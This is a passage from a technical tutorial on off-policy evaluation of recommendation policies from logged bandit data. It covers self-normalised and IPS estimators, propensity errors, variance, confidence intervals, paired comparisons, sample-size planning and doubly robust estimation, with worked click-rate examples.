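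V̂_SN = Σ w r / Σ w.

The self-normalized estimate on the eight-event log is 6/9, and with the other coding it is −3/9, exactly 1 lower. Swaminathan and Joachims point out in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that the estimate is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. IPS can go outside that range. Seldin notes that with uniform logging and clicks as rewards, a single IPS term can be as large as K.

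The self-normalised estimate equals the match average here, and it always does on a uniform log if the target policy makes one definite choice per context. Every match then has weight K and every other event has weight 0, so

V̂_SN = K × (sum of rewards at matches) / (K × T),

and K cancels. In this case the estimator is therefore unbiased, given at least one match.

On other logs it has a small bias, even though the numerator and the denominator are both right on average. Divided by n, the numerator has expected value V(π) and the denominator has expected value 1. The expected value of a ratio, however, is generally not the ratio of the expected values. To see how large the bias is, write the error as

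V̂_SN − V(π) = [average of w (r − V(π))] / [average of w].

The top has expected value zero. If it tends to be low when the bottom is low, dividing by the smaller number magnifies the low values, and the estimate is too low on average. If it tends to be high when the bottom is low, the estimate is too high on average. For a large log this gives

bias ≈ −E[ w² (r − V(π)) ] / n.

In the 10,000-event example, weights are 2 for young visitors and 10 for older ones, and the formula gives a bias of about +0.08/n. With 1,000 events, the bias is 0.008 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1.6 percentage points.

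The bias is only noticeable in tiny logs. With 20 events from the same site, more than a third of logs would contain no matching older visitor. The self-normalised estimate would then reflect only young visitors, who click more. IPS would also miss the older visitors' clicks in those logs, but their large weight in the other logs would make up for this on average.

The self-normalised estimate converges to V(π) as the log grows, as Swaminathan and Joachims proved, because its numerator converges to V(π) and its denominator to 1. Statisticians call it the Hájek estimator and call IPS the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

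Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare it with another correction, which subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σ w (r − β).

This is unbiased for any β chosen in advance, because the average weight has expected value 1, so the two β terms cancel on average. Setting β = 0 gives IPS. Jeunen and Gupta proved that in large logs the self-normalised estimator behaves like this one with β = V(π). The β that minimises the variance is

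β* = Cov(w, w r) / Var(w),

which is usually a different number, so using β* is at least as accurate in large logs.

The gain depends on the log. On a uniform log with a deterministic policy, β* equals V(π) and there is no gain. In the 10,000-event example, β* is 0.044 instead of 0.06, but using it reduces the variance by only about 0.5%. Jeunen and Gupta expect larger gains when the two policies differ greatly. In practice we have to estimate β* from the log, which brings back a bias of order 1/n unless we estimate it on a separate part of the data. Jeunen and Gupta still regard the self-normalised estimator as a convenient default for very small logs.

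### What "unbiased" means

An unbiased estimator equals V(π) on average over all possible logs, but its estimate from any one log can still be far from V(π).

If every visitor to a site would click on article 1, a target policy that always shows article 1 has value V(π) = 1. A log of one event, with the article chosen uniformly at random from three, contains article 1 and a click with probability 1/3, and IPS then gives 3. Otherwise it gives 0. The expected estimate is 1/3 × 3 = 1, which is correct, although no individual log gives that value.

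An unbiased estimate can still be too low far more often than it is too high. Suppose a policy always shows an article that had a propensity of 0.001, visitors click on it 5% of the time, and the log has 1,000 events. On average, such a log contains one match and 0.05 clicks on the article. About 95% of these logs contain no click on it, so the IPS estimate is zero. Nearly all the others contain one click, which has a weight of 1,000, so the estimated click rate is 100%. The average estimate over all possible logs is 5%, the true click rate.

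The guarantee also applies only to a policy chosen without looking at the log's rewards and actions. If we score many policies on one log and pick the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, because the policy was selected partly because of luck in the log. Swaminathan and Joachims give an extreme example. In terms of rewards, it has K contexts and K actions, and in each context one action earns 2 and the others earn 1. Suppose the log is uniform and contains each context at most once. A policy that repeats every logged action then has a weight of K at every event, so its IPS estimate is at least K. With 1,000 actions, the estimate is at least 1,000 per event, although no policy can have a value above 2.

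If we subtract 2 from every reward, a policy can get a high IPS estimate by avoiding the logged actions instead of copying them. The best policy now has a value of 0, and all the others have negative values. A policy that disagrees with the log at every event also has an IPS estimate of 0, because all its weights are zero. Swaminathan and Joachims call this problem propensity overfitting.

The self-normalised estimator limits the error by keeping its estimate within the range of the rewards, but the estimate can still be misleading. Suppose a policy recognises each visitor in the eight-event log, and shows the logged article to the three who clicked and a different one to the other five. IPS estimates its click rate at 9/8, or 112.5%, and the self-normalised estimator gives 100%. The usual precaution is to choose the policy using one part of the log and score it on another.

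If we choose two policies in advance, the difference between their IPS estimates is an unbiased estimate of the difference in their values, even though both estimates come from the same log. The ratio of the estimates is generally a biased estimate of the ratio of the values, so a figure such as "10% more clicks" has a small bias of the same kind as the self-normalised estimator's.

### When the recorded propensities are wrong

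If the log records p′ where the true propensity is p, the cancellation in line 2 of the proof leaves a factor behind:

E[V̂_IPS] = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) rₐ × p(a | x) / p′(a | x) ].

Dudík and colleagues derive the bias in an equivalent form. If every recorded propensity p′ equals the true propensity p multiplied by the same factor c, the expected estimate is V(π)/c, so recording propensities at half their true size doubles the estimate.

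Here are the results for the eight-event log, where the true propensity is 1/3:

| Recorded propensity | Average weight | IPS | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (correct) | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 1/6 (half) | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 2/3 (double) | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.667 |

The self-normalised estimate doesn't change, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The match average doesn't use propensities at all.

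A constant factor multiplies every IPS estimate by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. However, it biases comparisons with a click rate measured in some other way. With c = 0.9, a policy with a true click rate of 5% has an expected estimate of about 5.6%, so it would appear to beat a live policy with a measured rate of 5.2%.

This kind of error shows up in the average importance weight, which converges to 1/c instead of 1. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) proposes checks based on this average for an advertising log in which the available candidates varied with the context. That variation ruled out the two tests that Li and colleagues used on their search-engine log.

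Errors that differ between events are more troublesome. In the 10,000-event example, suppose the log records the older visitors' propensity as 0.2 when it was 0.1. Their clicks now have a weight of 5, so IPS gives (400 + 100)/10,000 = 5%. The self-normalised estimator divides the same 500 weighted clicks by a total weight of 7,500 and gives 6.7%. The true value is 6%, so the IPS estimate is too low and the self-normalised estimate is too high. A large gap between the two estimates in a long log is therefore a reason to check the propensities.

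Two errors can also cancel out in the average weight. Suppose the log also records the young visitors' propensity as 1/3 when it was 0.5. The weights are then 3 and 5, and the total weight is 2,500 × 3 + 500 × 5 = 10,000, so the average weight is 1. Both estimators give 7%. Calculating the average separately for each age group reveals the problem, since it is 1.5 for the young and 0.5 for the rest.

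The earlier test of how often an action appears can also find such errors. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) recommends grouping events by recorded probability and running the test within each group. In the example, article 3 would appear in half the events where the log gives it a probability of 1/3. The paper stresses that the recorded probability must be the one the system used for its random draw. A score calculated earlier in the process may differ.

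Random errors in the propensities also bias the IPS estimate, even when they average to zero. Suppose the true propensity is always 0.1, but the log randomly records 0.05 for half the events and 0.15 for the other half. The recorded propensities average 0.1, but the weights average (20 + 6.7)/2 = 13.3 instead of 10, so the IPS estimate is about a third too high. The self-normalised estimator corrects for this in a long log if the errors are unrelated to the visitors and their clicks.

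Each of these checks can miss problems when an analyst estimates the propensities from the log itself. Suppose the site's old system recognised keen readers but did not record who they were. It showed an article with probability 0.8 to keen readers, who click on it 10% of the time, and with probability 0.2 to everyone else, who click 2% of the time. The two groups are the same size, so a policy that always shows the article has a value of 6%. An analyst with no record of keenness sees that the article appeared in half of all events and uses p = 0.5.

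In 10,000 events, we expect 4,000 matches from keen readers, with 400 clicks, and 1,000 from the others, with 20 clicks. Each click has a weight of 2, so the IPS estimate is 840/10,000, or 8.4%. The average weight is 1, so the self-normalised estimate is also 8.4%. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) explains that the diagnostics fail here because they compare the propensities with the frequencies in the log, and the analyst has set the propensities equal to those frequencies. If the system had recorded its own probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, the clicks would have had weights of 1.25 and 5, and the estimate would have been (500 + 100)/10,000 = 6%, even with no record of who the keen readers were.

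## How much of the log is used and how large the error is

When the propensities are correct and overlap holds, the remaining error comes from chance in which visitors came, which actions the logging policy drew, and who clicked. Its size depends mostly on how often the logged action matches the one the target policy would have chosen.

### One event in K

A policy matches a uniform log on n/K events on average, so the estimate discards the other rewards, a fraction (K − 1)/K of the log. With K = 20 actions and n = 1,000,000 events, it uses about 50,000 rewards and discards the other 950,000. In 2011, Li and colleagues called this the main drawback of their method when K is large or data is expensive.

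Events discarded when evaluating one policy can be used to evaluate others. For example, the twenty policies that each show a different article to everybody use every event exactly once between them. If the site instead split the million visitors equally among M live tests, each candidate policy would get 1,000,000/M of them, so the log gives more precise estimates than live tests when there are more candidates than actions.

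### The variance of the two estimates

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the log is uniform and the target policy makes one definite choice per context. Write V for V(π).

The T matching rewards are independent, and each is 1 with probability V. One such reward has variance V(1 − V), so the average of T of them has variance V(1 − V)/T. In a large log T is close to n/K, which gives

variance of the match average ≈ K V(1 − V) / n.

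IPS averages w r over all n events. This product equals K if the event matches and the visitor clicks, which has probability V/K, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is V and its mean square is K² × V/K = K V, so

variance of IPS = (K V − V²) / n.

A live test of n visitors has variance V(1 − V)/n. Here are the results for K = 20 and n = 1,000,000, where the standard error is the square root of the variance:

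| Estimate | Variance × n, V = 0.04 | Standard error | Variance × n, V = 0.9 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match average | 0.77 | 0.00088 | 1.8 | 0.0013 |
| IPS | 0.80 | 0.00089 | 17.2 | 0.0041 |
| Live test of the same size | 0.038 | 0.00020 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |

The standard error of the match average is √20, or about 4.5, times that of the live test. The match average is therefore as precise as a live test with 50,000 visitors.

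The two offline estimates have similar variance at a 4% click rate, but at 90% the variance of IPS is almost ten times as large. This is because IPS divides by the expected number of matches instead of the actual number, T. In this log T typically varies by about 0.44% of its mean, which shifts an estimate of 0.04 by 0.0002 and an estimate of 0.9 by 0.004. Dividing by T is therefore better for common outcomes, such as a subscriber staying. IPS also works if we estimate the rare outcome, here the 10% who leave, and subtract the result from 1, which gives a variance numerator of 2.0.

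For a log with other propensities, the same calculation gives

variance of IPS = (E[w² r²] − V²) / n.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds w_max, then w² r² is at most w_max × w r, so the variance is at most w_max V/n. For a uniform log, w_max = K. Dudík and colleagues assume a limit of this kind in their analysis.

### A bound that holds for a given log size

The variance describes the typical error. Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues limits how often a large error can occur when a fixed policy is scored on a uniform log. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

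|match average − V| = O( √( K V ln(1/δ) / n ) ).

The constant in the O does not depend on the log or the policy. The proof writes the match average as G/T, where G is the total reward at the matches, and uses Chernoff's inequality to show that G and T are each probably close to their expected values. This inequality bounds the chance that a sum of independent variables between 0 and 1 is far from its mean.

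1. T has mean n/K. Chernoff's inequality bounds the probability that T is off by more than a share γ₁ of this by 2 exp(−n γ₁²/(3K)). Setting that equal to δ/2 gives γ₁ = √(3K ln(4/δ)/n).
2. G has mean nV/K. The same step gives γ₂ = √(3K ln(4/δ)/(nV)).
3. With probability at least 1 − δ both are within these limits, and then the error of G/T is at most (γ₁ + γ₂) V / (1 − γ₁).

For small γ₁ the last expression is of the order stated in the theorem, because γ₂V contains √V and γ₁V is smaller still.

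With K = 20, n = 1,000,000, V = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the three steps give γ₁ = 0.016, γ₂ = 0.081 and a maximum error of 0.0040. This is about 4.5 standard errors, so the bound is conservative. At V = 0.9 the bound is 0.030, or 23 standard errors. It is much looser there because the proof allows for G being high while T is low, but the two rise and fall together when nearly every match earns a reward.

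The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the error scales. Halving the error takes four times as many events, and so does keeping the same error with four times as many actions. On the Yahoo! logs of 2009, Li and colleagues found that errors in the estimated click rates did fall roughly as 1/√T.

### Effective sample size

On a log with unequal weights, the number of matches can give too good an impression of its precision. The *effective sample size* is the number of live visitors who would give an estimate with the same variance. The usual approximation is

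n_eff = n / E[w²],

the number of events divided by the mean squared weight. From a log, we can calculate it as (Σ w)² / Σ w².

When the log is uniform over K actions and the new policy is deterministic, 1/K of the events have weight K and the rest have weight 0. The mean squared weight is therefore K, so n_eff is n/K, which is the expected number of matches.

The earlier log of 10,000 events had 2,500 matches from young visitors, each with a weight of 2, and 500 from older visitors, each with a weight of 10. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 2,500 × 4 + 500 × 100 = 60,000, so the effective sample size is n_eff = 10,000²/60,000 = 1,667. This is smaller than the 3,000 matches in the log because the matches from older visitors are one sixth of the total but carry half the weight.

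The formula also shows why, for a randomised target policy, weighting the logged events is better than drawing an action from the policy and looking for a match. Suppose the policy chooses equally between two of twenty articles. Drawing an action leaves n/20 events. Weighting uses every event that shows either article, each with a weight of 10, so n_eff is n/10, twice as many.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) identifies several weak steps in the derivation of the approximation, the most important being that it ignores the rewards. In the example above, the self-normalised estimate is actually as precise as a live test of about 2,100 visitors, because the heavy weights fall on older visitors, whose clicks are rarer and so vary less.

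The approximation can also never exceed n, although a well-designed log can be more precise than a live test. In the earlier example with click rates of 90% and 10%, the best logging policy gave IPS a variance 24% below that of a live test, so the true effective sample size was about 1.3n, but the formula gives 0.9n. A worse problem is that the version calculated from a log can't reveal an infinite variance. It uses only the weights that occurred, and the infinite variance may come from huge weights too rare to have occurred yet.

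A variant includes the rewards. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) credits it to the statistician Art Owen:

(Σ w|r|)² / Σ (w r)².

With clicks as rewards, this is an effective number of clicks. The same log has 200 clicks with weight 2 and 20 with weight 10, so its effective number of clicks is 600²/2,800, or about 129. The relative standard error of IPS is close to one over the square root of this number. Here that is 8.8%, or about half a percentage point on an estimate of 6%.

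### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval for an IPS estimate is

V̂ ± 1.96 s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of w r over all n events, including those with weight 0. For the self-normalised estimator, the standard error is √(Σ w²(r − V̂)²) / Σ w. On a uniform log with 50,000 matches and 2,000 clicks, this gives 4.0% ± 0.17 percentage points.

These intervals assume that the average of w r is nearly normally distributed, which requires more events when a few large weights dominate. In the earlier example of an article with a propensity of 0.001 and a click rate of 5%, about 95% of logs of 1,000 events contain no click on that article. The interval is then 0 to 0, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only about 5% of logs.

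With 100,000 events we expect five clicks, and the interval contains the true value V 87% of the time. In nearly all the misses, the whole interval lies below V, because the log happens to have few clicks and both the estimate and the standard error are too small.

The normal interval does well when the weights are milder. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) ran 2,500 simulations in each of five environments. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 93% to 95% of the time when the logging policy's probabilities stayed away from zero. When the policy explored less and less as it learned, which made the weights grow, coverage was slightly too low in two environments.

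#### Intervals that do not need a large log

Some intervals have at least the stated coverage at any n. The simplest applies to a uniform log with 0/1 rewards and a deterministic policy. The number of clicks among T matches then has a binomial distribution, and a standard statistics package can calculate an exact binomial interval from the click and match counts.

Here are the half-widths of several 95% intervals for the running example, with V = 0.04, K = 20 and n = 1,000,000:

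| Method | Half-width | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.0017 | standard error |
| Exact binomial | 0.0017 | clicks and matches |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0028 | measured variance, largest possible weight |
| Chernoff, as in Theorem 2 | 0.0040 | K and V |
| Hoeffding | 0.027 | largest possible weight only |

The binomial interval has almost no drawback here, so there is little reason to use another on such a log. On other logs, the empirical Bernstein bound is a reasonable choice if the largest possible weight is moderate. Hoeffding's interval is far too wide because it allows for every event having a weight of 20, when only one in twenty does.

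Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, describe a case where depending on the largest weight is a serious handicap. A trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are 5 and the largest is 1,000. They construct intervals that don't require this maximum, by means of a betting game. To test whether V could equal some value v:

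1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each event, multiply the stake by 1 + λ(w r − v). The bet λ lies between 0 and 1/v and may depend only on earlier events.
3. Rule out v if the stake reaches 1/α.

If V equals v, the game is fair. For example, with v = 0.04, λ = 0.05 and K = 20, a click at a match nearly doubles the stake and every other event reduces it by 0.2%, so the expected stake doesn't change. In a fair game where the stake can't become negative, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If V is larger than v, a sensible series of bets makes the stake grow. The lower confidence limit is the smallest v for which the stake has not reached 1/α. Replacing w r with w(1 − r) gives a lower limit for 1 − V, and hence an upper limit for V.

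#### Checking the result more than once

This guarantee covers all sample sizes at once, whereas an ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. An analyst might score the new policy every day as the log grows and stop when the interval excludes the current policy's click rate. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance that at least one of the ten ordinary intervals misses the true value is about 19%.

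A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain V with probability at least 1 − α:

P( L_t ≤ V ≤ U_t for every t ) ≥ 1 − α.

The betting intervals stay valid however often the analyst checks them and whenever the analyst stops, even if the logging policy is learning at the same time. Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest updating the intervals as the log grows and deploying the new policy once the analyst can be confident that it is better than the current one.

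These intervals are wider than the normal interval at any particular n. One formula gives a width that shrinks at the best possible rate, √(log log n / n). In the running example, it puts the lower limit about 0.004 below the estimate, compared with 0.0017 for the normal interval. The upper limit is about 0.02 above the estimate, because w(1 − r) equals 20 at nearly every match and so varies much more than w r. On a uniform log, we can avoid this wide upper side by using only the matching events, each with a weight of 1. On other logs, subtracting predicted rewards helps.

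The betting version also assumes that V stays constant. In a simulation where the policy's value changed abruptly at event 1,000, the betting intervals stopped covering the average value so far. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a different construction that covers this average.

Scoring many policies creates a problem similar to checking many times. A simple correction is to use α/M for each of M policies. With 1,000 policies, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.06, so the intervals are only about twice as wide. This protects the comparison if the analyst chose the 1,000 policies before looking at the log.

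### Comparing two policies on the same log

Usually the question is whether a new policy π′ is better than another policy π. Calculating an interval for each and seeing whether they overlap wastes much of the log's information, because the two estimates share the same visitors and clicks. It is better to calculate the difference event by event:

V̂′ − V̂ = (1/n) Σ (w′ − w) r.

The standard error of the estimated difference between the two policies is the standard deviation of (w′ − w) r divided by √n. This formula accounts for the covariance between the two estimates, since the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. When both policies would choose the same action for a visitor, w′ = w and the event contributes zero to the estimated difference.

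Suppose that in the running example the two policies agree for 90% of visitors. For the other 10%, π's choices have a click rate of 4% and π′'s have 6%. The overall click rates are then 4.0% and 4.2%. The separate IPS intervals, about 3.8% to 4.2% and 4.0% to 4.4%, overlap. The paired difference has a variance numerator of 20 × 0.1 × (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.2 and a standard error of 0.00045. Its interval, 0.11 to 0.29 percentage points, excludes zero.

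A live test that split the same million visitors equally would have a standard error of 0.00040, so the log is nearly as precise, even though each policy matches only one event in twenty. For rare clicks, the two methods are about equally precise when the policies choose differently for 2/K of visitors, which is 10% for K = 20. If they differ less often, the log is more precise.

Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026) show in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* that, in the extreme case where both policies are identical, the weighted difference on one log is always zero, while the ordinary difference between two groups of live visitors varies as much as usual. They also warn that the weighted difference can be much noisier than the ordinary one when the policies differ a lot.

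*Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) compared paired and separate intervals in simulations. In one simulation, the two policies were similar and the true difference was 0.005. The separate intervals overlapped in every setting tested, so that method never detected the difference. The paired methods did better, especially when they also corrected for the random total weight.

That correction matters for common outcomes, as it does for a single policy. At V = 0.9 with 10% disagreement, the variance numerator of the paired difference is 3.6. Subtracting 0.9 from every reward first, as with the constant β earlier, reduces it to 0.36 without causing bias.

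Waudby-Smith and colleagues also give a confidence sequence for the difference, based on w′r − [1 − w(1 − r)]. It avoids dividing the error rate α between two sequences, but it loses the advantage of pairing. For two identical policies, the expression reduces to w − 1, which still varies from event to event.

### Choosing the size of the log

The formulas make it possible to plan n before collecting anything.

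1. **Choose the question and the precision.** This is either a half-width h for the interval around one policy's value, or the smallest difference Δ that would change a decision.
2. **Estimate the variance per event, σ².** For one policy scored by IPS it is E[w² r²] − V², and for a paired difference E[(w′ − w)² r²] − (V′ − V)². Neither needs a log of rewards. The designer knows π and the planned propensities, so it is enough to take a sample of past visitors, add up π(a | x)²/p(a | x) × the predicted click rate over all actions, and average the sums. Douglas and colleagues minimise the same quantity when they design a logging policy. For a difference, (π′ − π)² replaces π².
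3. **Calculate n.** For a 95% interval, n = 1.96² σ²/h². For an 80% chance that a 95% interval for a true difference Δ excludes zero, n = 7.85 σ²/Δ², where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)².
4. **Count the clicks to expect where weights are largest.** If visitors in some group get the target policy's choice with probability 0.001, the expected number of clicks there is n × the group's share of traffic × 0.001 × its click rate. If this is only five or so and the group matters to the result, the normal interval will be too narrow.
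5. **Convert n into time.** If only 5% of visits get a random article, every logged event takes twenty visits. The log should also cover whole weeks, since weekend visitors may behave differently.

Here are some results for a uniform log with K = 20 and click rates of about 4%:

| Question | σ² | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| One policy's click rate to within ±0.1 points (match average) | 0.77 | 2,950,000 |
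| A 0.2-point difference, policies agree for 90% of visitors | 0.20 | 390,000 |
| A 0.2-point difference, policies never agree | 1.64 | 3,200,000 |
| A 0.2-point difference, live test with an equal split | 0.16 | 310,000 |

If 5% of visits get random articles, the second row requires 7.8 million visits in total. A live test needs fewer visitors for this single comparison, but the log can be reused for the next candidate. The required n grows in proportion to K, so a uniform log becomes impractical with thousands of actions.

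If the interval is still too wide, a longer log may not fix it. Bottou and colleagues separate two sources of uncertainty by leaving out events whose weight exceeds some limit. Suppose 2% of the target policy's choices have such weights, and the other 98% contribute 0.049 ± 0.001 to its value. The click rate on the omitted 2% is between 0 and 1, so they add between 0 and 0.02, and V lies between 0.048 and 0.070. More events from the same logging policy would shrink the 0.001, but the site has to show the rare actions more often to reduce the 0.02.

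## Reducing the error with a reward model or capped weights

Event 1 of the eight-event log does not match the target policy, so IPS gives it a weight of zero, but it is still informative. It records a visitor under 30, to whom the policy would have shown article 3, and we may be able to predict how often such visitors click on that article. The reward for article 2 can also help train the prediction model, for instance by showing how often people under 30 click on anything.

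### The direct method

A reward model r̂(a, x) predicts μ(a, x), the average reward of action a in context x. It can be a table of click rates, a regression or a neural network. The *direct method* averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would choose, over every visitor in the log:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a | x) r̂(a, x) ], with the outer sum over all n events.

There are no importance weights, so the variance is usually small. The bias is the model's average error on the policy's choices. Writing Δ(a, x) = r̂(a, x) − μ(a, x), it is

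E[ Σₐ π(a | x) Δ(a, x) ].

Suppose visitors under 30 have an 8% chance of clicking on article 3 and a 2% chance of clicking on article 1, while for older visitors the chances are 2% and 4%. A model that ignores age, fitted on a uniform log, predicts 5% for article 3 and 3% for article 1. The direct method then estimates the value of the usual target policy at 4%, but the true value is 6%. A longer log doesn't help, because 5% and 3% are the best predictions such a model can make.

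This model underestimates the reward of a personalised policy. A reward model can also overestimate a policy's reward, particularly if the policy picks the action with the highest prediction, since some of those predictions are high by mistake. In a study of search results, Dudík and colleagues found that the direct method overstated the known reward of the existing policy by about 21%.

### The doubly robust estimator

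The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and uses the logged rewards to correct it:

V̂_DR = V̂_DM + (1/n) Σ w (r − r̂(a, x)).

The second term is a weighted average of the differences between the observed rewards and the predictions for the same actions. For the eight-event log, suppose a model fitted on earlier traffic predicts a reward of 0.4 for article 3 among visitors under 30 and 0.5 for article 1 among the rest.

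| Events | Prediction for π's choice | Weighted correction | Contribution of each event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4, 5, 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 3 × (0 − 0.4) = −1.2 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to 5.7, so the estimate is 5.7/8, or about 0.71. The direct method gives 0.45 and IPS gives 0.75.

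With correct propensities and overlap, the doubly robust estimator is unbiased however poor the model is. To prove this, take a model fitted on other data, so that we can treat r̂ as fixed. Hold one event's context and full list of rewards fixed too, and average over the logging policy's draw:

(1) E[ w (r − r̂(a, x)) | x, r₁, …, r_K ] = Σₐ p(a | x) × (π(a | x) / p(a | x)) × (rₐ − r̂(a, x))

(2) = Σₐ π(a | x) rₐ − Σₐ π(a | x) r̂(a, x).

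Adding the direct method's term for this event, Σₐ π(a | x) r̂(a, x), cancels the last sum in line 2. This leaves Σₐ π(a | x) rₐ, whose average over visitors is V(π).

The estimator reduces to IPS if the model always predicts 0, and to V̂_β, which subtracts β from every reward, if the model always predicts a constant β.

If the log records p′ instead of the true propensity p, the bias becomes

E[ Σₐ π(a | x) (1 − p/p′) Δ(a, x) ].

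This is zero if either the propensities or the model's predictions are exactly right, which is why the estimator is called "doubly robust". Small errors in both cause little bias, because they are multiplied together. Suppose V(π) is 6%, the model's predictions are 2 points too low, and p/p′ is 0.9. The direct method then gives 4% on average, IPS 5.4% and the doubly robust estimator 5.8%. Large errors can make the doubly robust estimator more biased than the direct method. If the recorded propensities are a third of their true size, it averages 10%, which is 4 points from the true value, while the direct method is still only 2 points off.

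Missing overlap can also bias this estimator, because it relies on the model's prediction for any action the log never shows, with no logged rewards to correct it. In the earlier example, sports fans would click on an unlogged match report 12% of the time. If the model predicted 1%, the long-run estimate would be 3.5% for a policy worth 9%. Natsubori and colleagues consider it almost impossible to get an accurate model when the log is very small and the actions are new.

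### What a reward model can and cannot remove

For a policy that makes one definite choice per context, Theorem 3.5 of Dudík and colleagues splits the variance into three parts. With correct propensities,

n × variance = Var[μ] + E[ σ² / p ] + E[ Δ² (1 − p) / p ].

Here μ, Δ and p refer to the action π would choose for a visitor, and σ² is the variance of that action's reward among visitors with the same context.

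- **Var[μ] is the difference between visitors.** Some are likelier to click than others, and the log contains a random sample of them. A live test has this variance too.
- **E[σ²/p] is the noise in the rewards.** A visitor with a 4% chance of clicking either clicks or doesn't. A live test has σ² here, and weighting multiplies it by 1/p.
- **E[Δ²(1 − p)/p] comes from the model's errors.** Whether an event matches is random, so the correction for those errors is random as well. This part is zero if the model is perfect or the logging policy always makes π's choice.

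The formula for IPS has μ² in place of Δ², because IPS is equivalent to using a reward model that always predicts zero. A perfect model has Δ = 0, which removes the third part but does not reduce the noise. The table gives n × variance for a uniform log with K = 20.

| Click rates on π's choices | Visitors | Noise | Third part for IPS | IPS total | Match average | Doubly robust, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
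| 4% for everyone | 0 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 90% for everyone | 0 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 95% for half, 5% for half | 0.20 | 0.95 | 8.6 | 9.75 | 5.0 | 1.15 |

Even a perfect reward model barely reduces the error when clicks are rare, because almost all the variance is noise. The model helps a great deal when everybody clicks at the same high rate, but so does dividing by the number of matches, which requires no model. The model is most useful in the last row, where it can predict which visitors will respond.

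With a bad model, the estimate remains unbiased but can be much noisier than IPS. If the model predicts 50% in the first row, Δ² is 0.21 and the total rises to 4.8, six times the variance of IPS.

### Early tests

In the early 2010s Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets, with 214 to 20,000 examples and 4 to 26 classes. They treated each class as an action. Since the correct class is known, they could calculate a policy's true error rate and then hide most of the information to imitate a bandit log:

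1. Split the dataset in half, and train a classifier on the first half to serve as the target policy.
2. Measure its true error rate on the second half.
3. For each example in the second half, pick a class uniformly at random and reveal only whether it is correct.
4. Estimate the error rate from this log by each method. Repeat steps 3 and 4 500 times.

IPS and the doubly robust estimator showed almost no bias, while the direct method, which used a linear model, showed much more. The doubly robust estimator also had a lower root mean squared error than IPS, but the conditions favoured it. Each example had one fixed label, so the rewards had little of the noise that a model can't remove, and the researchers fitted the model on fully labelled data, which a real log doesn't provide.

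The second test used visits to a web portal in March 2010 by about 3.9 million browser cookies, each described by 5,000 yes-or-no features. The estimators had to recover the average number of visits, 23.8, from samples that over-represented some kinds of user, with known sampling probabilities. The doubly robust estimator's root mean squared error was on average 13.6% lower than that of IPS, which would need about a third more data to match it. The gain came from lower variance.

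### Fitting the model on separate data

The proof above fails if r̂ depends on the rewards it predicts. Suppose a model memorises the eight-event log, predicting the logged reward for each logged action and 0 for everything else. Every gap r − r̂ is then zero, so the correction is also zero, and the estimate is 2/8 = 0.25 instead of 0.75. Over many such logs, the estimate would average V(π)/3. Ordinary overfitting is milder, but it also shrinks the gaps, so the correction understates the model's errors.

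Setting aside part of the log for fitting solves this at the cost of a smaller sample for evaluation. *Cross-fitting* avoids most of the cost. *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses it with three parts:

1. Divide the log at random into three equal parts.
2. For each part, fit a reward model on the other two.
3. Calculate the doubly robust estimate on each part with the model that has not seen it, and average the three estimates.

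Cross-fitting the reward model doesn't help if the policy was trained on the same log. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this on policies that treat the top-scoring fraction of people. Cross-fitting only the reward model gave estimates even more optimistic than the ordinary doubly robust ones. Training the policy on one part of the log and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58–92%. But this measures how well the training procedure does on part of the data, which is slightly different from the value of the policy trained on all of it.

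### Capping, shrinking and switching

The noise term σ²/p is very large where the propensity is tiny, and no reward model can reduce it. Smaller weights can, if we accept some bias. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, replace w in the doubly robust correction with a smaller weight ŵ. The bias is then

E[ (ŵ − w)(r − r̂(a, x)) ],

so reducing a weight costs little where the model is accurate. There are several ways to choose ŵ:

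- **Capping** uses ŵ = min(w, λ), so no weight exceeds λ.
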